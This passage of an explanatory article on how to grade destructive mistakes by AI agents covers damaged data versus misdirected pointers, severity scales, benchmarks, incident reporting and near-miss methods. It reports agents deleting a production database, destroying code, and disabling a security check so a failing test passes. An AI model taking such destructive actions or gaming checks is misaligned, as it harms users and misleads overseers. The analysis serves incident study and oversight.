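| Data corruption | Damage to data that breaks an application without deleting anything | 10 |

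The overwritten notes would probably count as a destructive operation, since the paper's discussion of that type includes overwriting. The deleted index doesn't quite fit, because the loss isn't permanent and the computer still works. The redirected link fits none of the types while everything appears to run normally.

Environment corruption is the type closest to pointer damage. The paper's example is an agent that reorganised a project during a migration and broke the dependencies between its parts. But the type also covers other changes to an operating system, so the counts don't show that agents damage data five times as often as pointers. Some of the 134 destructive operations may also have been pointer damage. For example, a user who reports that an agent "permanently deleted" a branch may not know that Git still has the commits.

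Al Hasan and Biswas also note that public reports lean towards severe, easily observed failures, so the count probably misses many misdirected and stale pointers.

The study recorded the consequences separately. Something stopped working properly in 411 incidents, and users lost data in 170. Damage that left the data intact was therefore very common, but much of it consisted of crashes and faulty code, and the study doesn't separate out broken pointers.

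Two trained annotators labelled samples of 30 and 39 reports almost exactly as the first author had, with Cohen's kappas of 0.93 and 1.00, so people can evidently apply these types consistently. But the types don't distinguish damage to pointers from damage to data, so a new study would have to return to the original reports to count pointer damage.

### Where silent damage belongs

Al Hasan and Biswas graded each incident from 1 to 5. Level 5 is immediate, irreversible harm, and level 4 is a severe failure that people can repair with a lot of manual work. Level 3 is silent degradation, such as when an agent disables a security check to get past a failing test. Level 2 covers code that is harder to maintain, and level 1 covers trivial style issues. They placed 150 incidents at level 5 and 176 at level 4, together almost 60% of the total.

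The overwritten notes would be level 5 even if they mattered little to their owner, because the definition of that level includes irreversibility but not size. The deletion of the index is neither silent nor laborious to repair, so it would probably be level 2 or below, although neither of those levels describes it.

The same redirected link could be level 3, 4 or 5, depending on when someone grades it. It is silent degradation while nobody has noticed it. If staff discover it and spend a week sorting invoices into the right folders, it becomes a recoverable failure that took extensive work. If the payment program has sent money that the company can't get back, it is irreversible harm.

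Putting silent damage in the middle of the scale is questionable, because silence describes how long harm can continue rather than how severe it is. In one of the paper's own level 5 examples, an agent set up an oversized cloud database and some duplicate services for a small project, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The failure became critical because it was silent for so long. The graders evidently based the level on the final bill. A grader who sees a misdirected pointer early can't know how much harm it will eventually do, and might leave it at level 3.

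The other example of level 5 is an agent that deleted more than 3,000 lines of working code. If the developer had already committed those lines to Git, they were recoverable and the incident belongs at level 4. Nobody can reliably choose between the two highest levels without knowing what copies existed.

### What safety tests count as destructive

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and sorts the risks they cover into ten categories. One category is tool misuse, where the agent has a reasonable goal but carries it out badly. It includes "destructive side effects", which cover deleting files, overwriting data and sending unintended messages.

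The overwritten notes clearly belong there, and so does the deleted index if an index counts as a file. The redirected link again has no obvious place. The survey has a related category, incorrect parameters, for an agent that itself uses a wrong target, such as the wrong account for a transfer, and describes this as the most common way that tool use fails. But an agent that meant to change the link hasn't passed a wrong value to its own tool. It has left a wrong target for others to use, and the harm comes later, when somebody else's program follows the link.

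A test that ends when the agent finishes its task would miss that harm. To catch it, a benchmark would have to run the payment program afterwards and check which invoices it paid.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The researchers ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W was only 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered different risks. Still, a good score on one safety test is weak evidence of how an agent would do on another. A developer who reports few destructive actions therefore needs to explain what the test counted.

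### What counts as a reportable incident

Public incident databases use broader categories. The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it could happen. The redirected link would be a hazard during the afternoon and an incident after the payment program ran that night.

The monitor's entry for PocketOS classifies the deletion as an incident because it harmed property and communities, and lists the types of harm as economic or property damage and reputational damage. The entry also lists the industries and groups affected and the AI system's task, but has no field for what kind of thing the agent damaged or whether anyone recovered it. The property label is reasonable even though PocketOS got its data back, because the outage itself was costly. But the same label would fit a permanent loss, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the data was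 recovered.

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar. Makers of high-risk AI systems have to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An agent might empty an address record and cut a power company off from its control systems for a day, until engineers restore the record and everything works again. That disruption would be serious, but not irreversible in any ordinary sense.

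The incident could still qualify on other grounds, since the definition also covers deaths, serious harm to health and serious harm to property. Regulators could also read "irreversible" as referring to lasting consequences of the disruption. Read literally, though, the infrastructure clause alone would never cover a pointer failure that engineers can fully repair, however many people it affected. Owiredu-Ashley's scale would rate the same failure at least L4, above the permanent loss of any one user's files.

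## Should the two be graded separately, and with what weights?

A company that grades its agents' mistakes could treat damaged data and damaged pointers in three ways. It could record the kind of damage without letting it affect the grade. It could ignore the kind and grade only by how recoverable the damage is, how far it reaches and how long it lasts. Or it could give damage to shared pointers a higher grade by default, because many people and programs depend on them. Several sources defend parts of these positions, but none seems to apply them to data and pointers, so applying them here is an inference.

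### Recording the kind of damage

The best reason to record the kind of damage is that it affects what people should do first, as the recovery evidence in earlier sections shows.

| Damage | Sensible first response | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file on a disk | Stop writing to the disk and switch off any scheduled TRIM run | Saving new work or installing recovery software on the same disk |
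| Deleted Git branch | Postpone Git's clean-up and look for the last commit in the log | Clearing out "unused" objects |
| Lost search index | Rebuild it from the files | Rebuilding it on a disk that also holds deleted files |
| Misdirected link | Stop programs that write through it, then point it back | Pointing it back and forgetting what people saved in the wrong place |

The right response to one kind of damage can make the other kind permanent. Rebuilding an index writes new data to the disk, so if the agent also deleted files there, the rebuild could overwrite them. Someone who saw only a recoverability grade wouldn't know about this risk.

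A separate field also helps a company find causes. If most of a month's mistakes destroyed files, better backups might help most. If most redirected links, the company would do better to check where each link leads. The entry should record how the damage happened as well as what was damaged, for example "data, through a wrong path", because several known incidents began with a wrong name or path and ended with destroyed files.

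Owiredu-Ashley defends the general principle, calling a harm's category and severity "orthogonal", or independent. For example, a privacy harm could be a draft the user can still discard or a disclosure nobody can take back. The instructions for reviewing agents' logs in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) follow the same principle, with separate fields for what the agent affected, whether the harm is reversible and how severe it is.

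*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps the two less separate. It has a language model record the type of each error and then score its severity from 0 to 10, but it reserves scores of 8.5 and above for damage such as data loss and destructive operations. Taken literally, this rule would give the permanent deletion of a worthless temporary file at least 8.5. The model is also told to consider the context, which may prevent such results.

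The main objection to a separate field is that people often don't know the kind of damage at first, and a wrong entry could do harm. If someone sees an empty folder and records "pointer", everyone may keep working while new files overwrite the old ones. The field should allow "unknown", and responders should treat unknown damage as data damage until they have checked. Pausing work on one disk for an hour usually does less harm than losing what was on it.

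### Grading only the consequences

The argument for leaving the kind of damage out of the grade is that it is only a proxy for severity. Lost data seems worse than a broken pointer mainly because the loss is more often permanent. Once a grader knows whether the damage is permanent, whom it affects and how long it lasted, knowing which kind it was adds little. The classification also depends on which layer of the system the grader looks at, while the harm stays the same.

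Some published schemes leave out the kind of damage, although they don't give this argument for it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases its illustrative severity ratings on the scope and reversibility of the harm, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem before it did harm.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the method banks use to estimate losses on loans. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by the "blast radius", which is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach. Severity depends on the chance of recovery, which is the chance that someone detects the harm multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose people notice a redirected link only 30% of the time but can repair it 99% of the time when they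 do. The chance of recovery is then about 30%, compared with 50% for a deletion that is always noticed and can be reversed half the time.

However, the grade can't depend on recoverability alone. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action that can be compensated for later may still cause serious harm, or affect people before anyone can compensate for it. The grade also has to reflect what the data was worth, which recoverability, reach and delay don't measure.

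Someone often has to assign a grade before the consequences are known, as on the first day of the PocketOS incident. At that stage, the kind of damage is only weak evidence of how serious they will be. PocketOS got its deleted database back, while a script that was only supposed to rename files destroyed hundreds of images. The kind of damage is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for setting the grade.

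### Higher grades for shared pointers

The argument for grading pointer damage higher by default is that a grader can easily underestimate how much depends on a pointer. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) varies six properties of test scenarios, including scale, system dependency and reversibility, to see how agents respond to risk. Scale is the number of things an action directly touches, while system dependency is how far other people and systems rely on them. A grader who counted only changed records would have missed nearly all the harm in the AWS failure of October 2025, which began with one empty address record.

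Owiredu-Ashley's scale comes closest to this default because it ranks any effect on shared state above a permanent loss to one user. But it covers all shared state, including data, not just pointers.

Shang and colleagues also give a good counterexample. Many systems may depend on a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, but restarting it briefly has only a trivial effect. Shared data, such as a price list, can be as important as a shared pointer. If the grade already includes reach, a higher default for shared pointers counts the same users twice.

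The default is more useful for deciding what to deal with first. Until someone has measured the reach, it is reasonable to treat damage to anything widely shared as urgent. The grade can be revised afterwards, for example lowered if the pointer led to a folder nobody used.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple formula for the expected loss shows how reach, delay and permanence combine:

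expected loss = N × (c × t + p × v)

N is the number of users affected, c is the cost per user for each hour the fault lasts, and t is the number of hours until someone repairs it. The chance that a user permanently loses the work at stake is p, and v is the value of that work. All numbers here are invented, with c = $5 and v = $500.

| Mistake | N | t | p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a shared index | 200 | 2.1 hours | 0.001 | $2,200 |
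| An agent destroys one user's file | 1 | 0 | 1 | $500 |
| An agent misdirects a shared link | 200 | 506 hours | 0.2 | $526,000 |

The index and the link each take two hours to repair. Users notice the missing index within six minutes, but nobody notices the misdirected link for three weeks. The link has a higher p because people may save new files over old ones or pay suppliers who won't return the money. For the destroyed file, t is zero because the whole loss happens at once.

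The order of the index and the file depends on the numbers:

- **Users:** The index costs $11 per user, so its loss is smaller than the file's with 45 users ($495) and larger with 46 ($506).
- **Time:** With 200 users, the index is the lesser loss only if someone repairs it within 24 minutes.
- **Chance of permanent loss:** Changing p for the index can't reverse the order, because the outage alone costs $2,100. If the repair were instant, the two losses would be equal at p = 0.005, or one expected permanent loss among the 200 users.
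- **Value:** If each user's work were worth more than $2,625, destroying one file would be worse than losing the index.

The misdirected link would cost $2,630 even if it had only one user. For that user, the link becomes worse than a destroyed file after 80 hours. About 96% of the $526,000 comes from the three weeks when nobody noticed it. If people noticed the link as quickly as they noticed the index, and p were also 0.001, the two would cost the same.

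These results show that no fixed weight for data damage would work, because the weight needed depends on the number of users. To rank the destroyed file level with the index, a grader would have to multiply the file's loss by 0.44 with 20 users, 4.4 with 200, and 44 with 2,000.

The formula also has weaknesses. It puts the cost of the misdirected link at more than five times the $100,000 cost of destroying all 200 users' files, partly because it applies the $5 hourly rate through nights and weekends. If it counted only 120 working hours over the three weeks, the link would cost $142,000. The true cost could be lower still if people find workarounds.

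A more serious weakness is that an average can be the same for scattered losses and for a disaster. With p = 0.001, the risk of permanent loss from the missing index adds $100 to the total whether each user has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500 or there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all users lose $500 at once. A company that couldn't survive losing all the data at once should count the second risk more heavily.

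Owiredu-Ashley found a similar problem when testing a defence against attacks on an agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of test runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. Three runs are too few to judge the defence, but they are a good reason to report the worst cases alongside the average.

### Should the grade depend on luck?

Suppose an agent deletes what it believes is the only copy of a file worth $500, but an administrator finds a backup the agent couldn't have known about. Restoring the file takes two hours, so the loss is only $10. The agent was still as reckless as if there had been no backup. If the company records only the $10 loss, it may let the agent delete files again where there is no backup.

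Data can also be lost when an agent has been careful. An agent might check the path and make and test a backup before changing a file, only for an unrelated disk failure to destroy both copies. The loss is real, but it doesn't show that the agent behaved badly. The outcome matters for compensating users and choosing what to repair first, but how the agent acted matters more when a company decides what it may do next.

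People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. When eight of the students were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

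The same thing happened with gambles, where raters could not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. When a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

In another experiment, students trusted a lucky classmate more than an unlucky one who had made a better decision. They imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20. The classmate first chose a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. But when both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and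 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 participants thought outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success. These studies looked at decisions by doctors, patients and gamblers, but someone grading an AI agent could easily make the same mistake.

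Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. An agent's log often contains the files it read and the checks it ran, so a grader has less need to judge the decision by its result.

Outcomes can also show how risky a repeated action is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance at each step. If an agent deletes files without checking and has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong one each time, it has a 63% chance of deleting a wrong file at least once in 100 deletions. The habit deserves a poor grade even though most deletions do no harm.

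### Near misses in aviation and medicine

Aviation has long had a way to grade events that could have been much worse. EU rules, reproduced by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), require a grade for "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". The grader identifies the worst likely accident the event could have led to and judges how close the event came to causing it. The grader then combines that accident's severity and probability into one score, using the method in the rules' annex, published on EUR-Lex.

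Airlines also use a method described in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The grader asks what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how effective the remaining barriers were. Scores run from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500 for the worst. According to slides in ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, the grader considers only the barriers that still stood between the event and the accident, not how likely the event was to happen.

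In medicine, the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, created for US veterans' hospitals, grades actual harm by the patient's condition and a near miss by the most likely "worst case". In an adapted version, the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, staff who stop a suicide attempt, for example, would grade it as catastrophic because the patient could have died. The original matrix gives a catastrophic event the top score, however rare it is. The VA center explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that near misses get the same scrutiny as events that injured someone.

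If graders follow the hospital rule literally, a mistake that nearly killed a patient but did no harm counts as catastrophic, while the same mistake could count as minor if it caused a slight injury. Graders can avoid this inconsistency by recording both actual and potential severity for every incident. This would also suit agents, because a deletion can cause a small loss and still come close to causing a huge one.

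Grading potential severity is also risky, because graders can imagine a catastrophe after almost any mistake. ICAO avoids some of this by asking for the most credible outcome instead of the worst. For agents, a reasonable rule would be to grade the mistake as if any lucky coincidence hadn't happened, but to count the safeguards that someone maintained on purpose. For example, a payment program that rejects invoices from previous years can lower the potential severity, but an accountant who notices the old invoices only because she happened to open the wrong folder should not.

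A grader should also record which safeguard stopped the harm, because the agent may behave differently without it. When Shang and colleagues removed any chance to review an action before it took effect, models chose an unsafe action in 45 of 86 cases where they had previously acted safely. The test covered only each model's next step, so it doesn't show how many of those cases would have ended in damage.

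A company can't simply copy the aviation method. ICAO notes that the method was designed only for aviation, that each organisation needs its own model of the barriers, and that nobody has reviewed the process since 2010. The company would have to work out which safeguards protect its files and how often they fail.

### A short grading form

The proposed form below combines the most useful parts of these approaches. Nobody has tested whether different graders would fill it in the same way.

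| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Kind of damage | Data, pointer, both or unknown, and how the agent caused it |
| Recoverability | What recovery takes, who can do it and when the chance expires |
| Reach | The people and programs that relied on what the agent damaged |
| Time to detection | How long the damage existed before someone noticed |
| Actual severity | The loss that occurred, including the cost of the repair |
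| Potential severity | The most credible loss without luck, and any safeguard that limited it |

Suppose that "low" severity means a loss of less than $1,000, "medium" means $1,000 to $100,000, and "high" means more than $100,000. These limits are arbitrary, and a large company would probably choose higher ones. By this standard, the destroyed file in the earlier example is low severity, the lost index is medium, and the misdirected link is high.

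The form can apply to three very different cases. The first is the deletion of PocketOS's database. In the second, from Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent's undo command dropped a contributor's commit from a Git branch. In the third, which is invented, an agent redirects the "current" link for 200 staff, and an accountant happens to notice 30 minutes later, before the payment program runs.

| Field | PocketOS | Dropped commit | Redirected link |
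|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of damage | Data, and access to the backups | Pointer, which left the commit orphaned | Pointer, now misdirected |
| Recoverability | Only the hosting company could restore the data | Probably through Git's log for 30 days, and the file is still on disk | One command, then a search for files saved in the wrong folder |
| Reach | PocketOS, the rental companies and their customers | One contributor | 200 staff and the payment program |
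| Time to detection | Less than ten minutes | Immediate in the test, but unknown in ordinary use | 30 minutes |
| Actual severity | Probably medium or high, though no cost is public | Low | Low, at about $500 |
| Potential severity | High, if no copy had survived | Low | High, if nobody had noticed for three weeks |

The potential severity of the PocketOS incident depends on whether the hosting company's disaster backups count as a safeguard or as luck. The company kept them on purpose, so from its point of view they were a safeguard. But the customer didn't know about them, and nothing suggests that the agent did either. A grader assessing the company's systems could reasonably enter a lower potential severity than one deciding whether to trust the agent with another database.

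The dropped commit and the redirected link are both pointer damage with low actual severity, but they need different follow-up. The contributor needs the commit back, and a check before the undo would prevent a repeat. The redirected link needs a fuller investigation, since the loss stayed near $500 only because an accountant happened to look.
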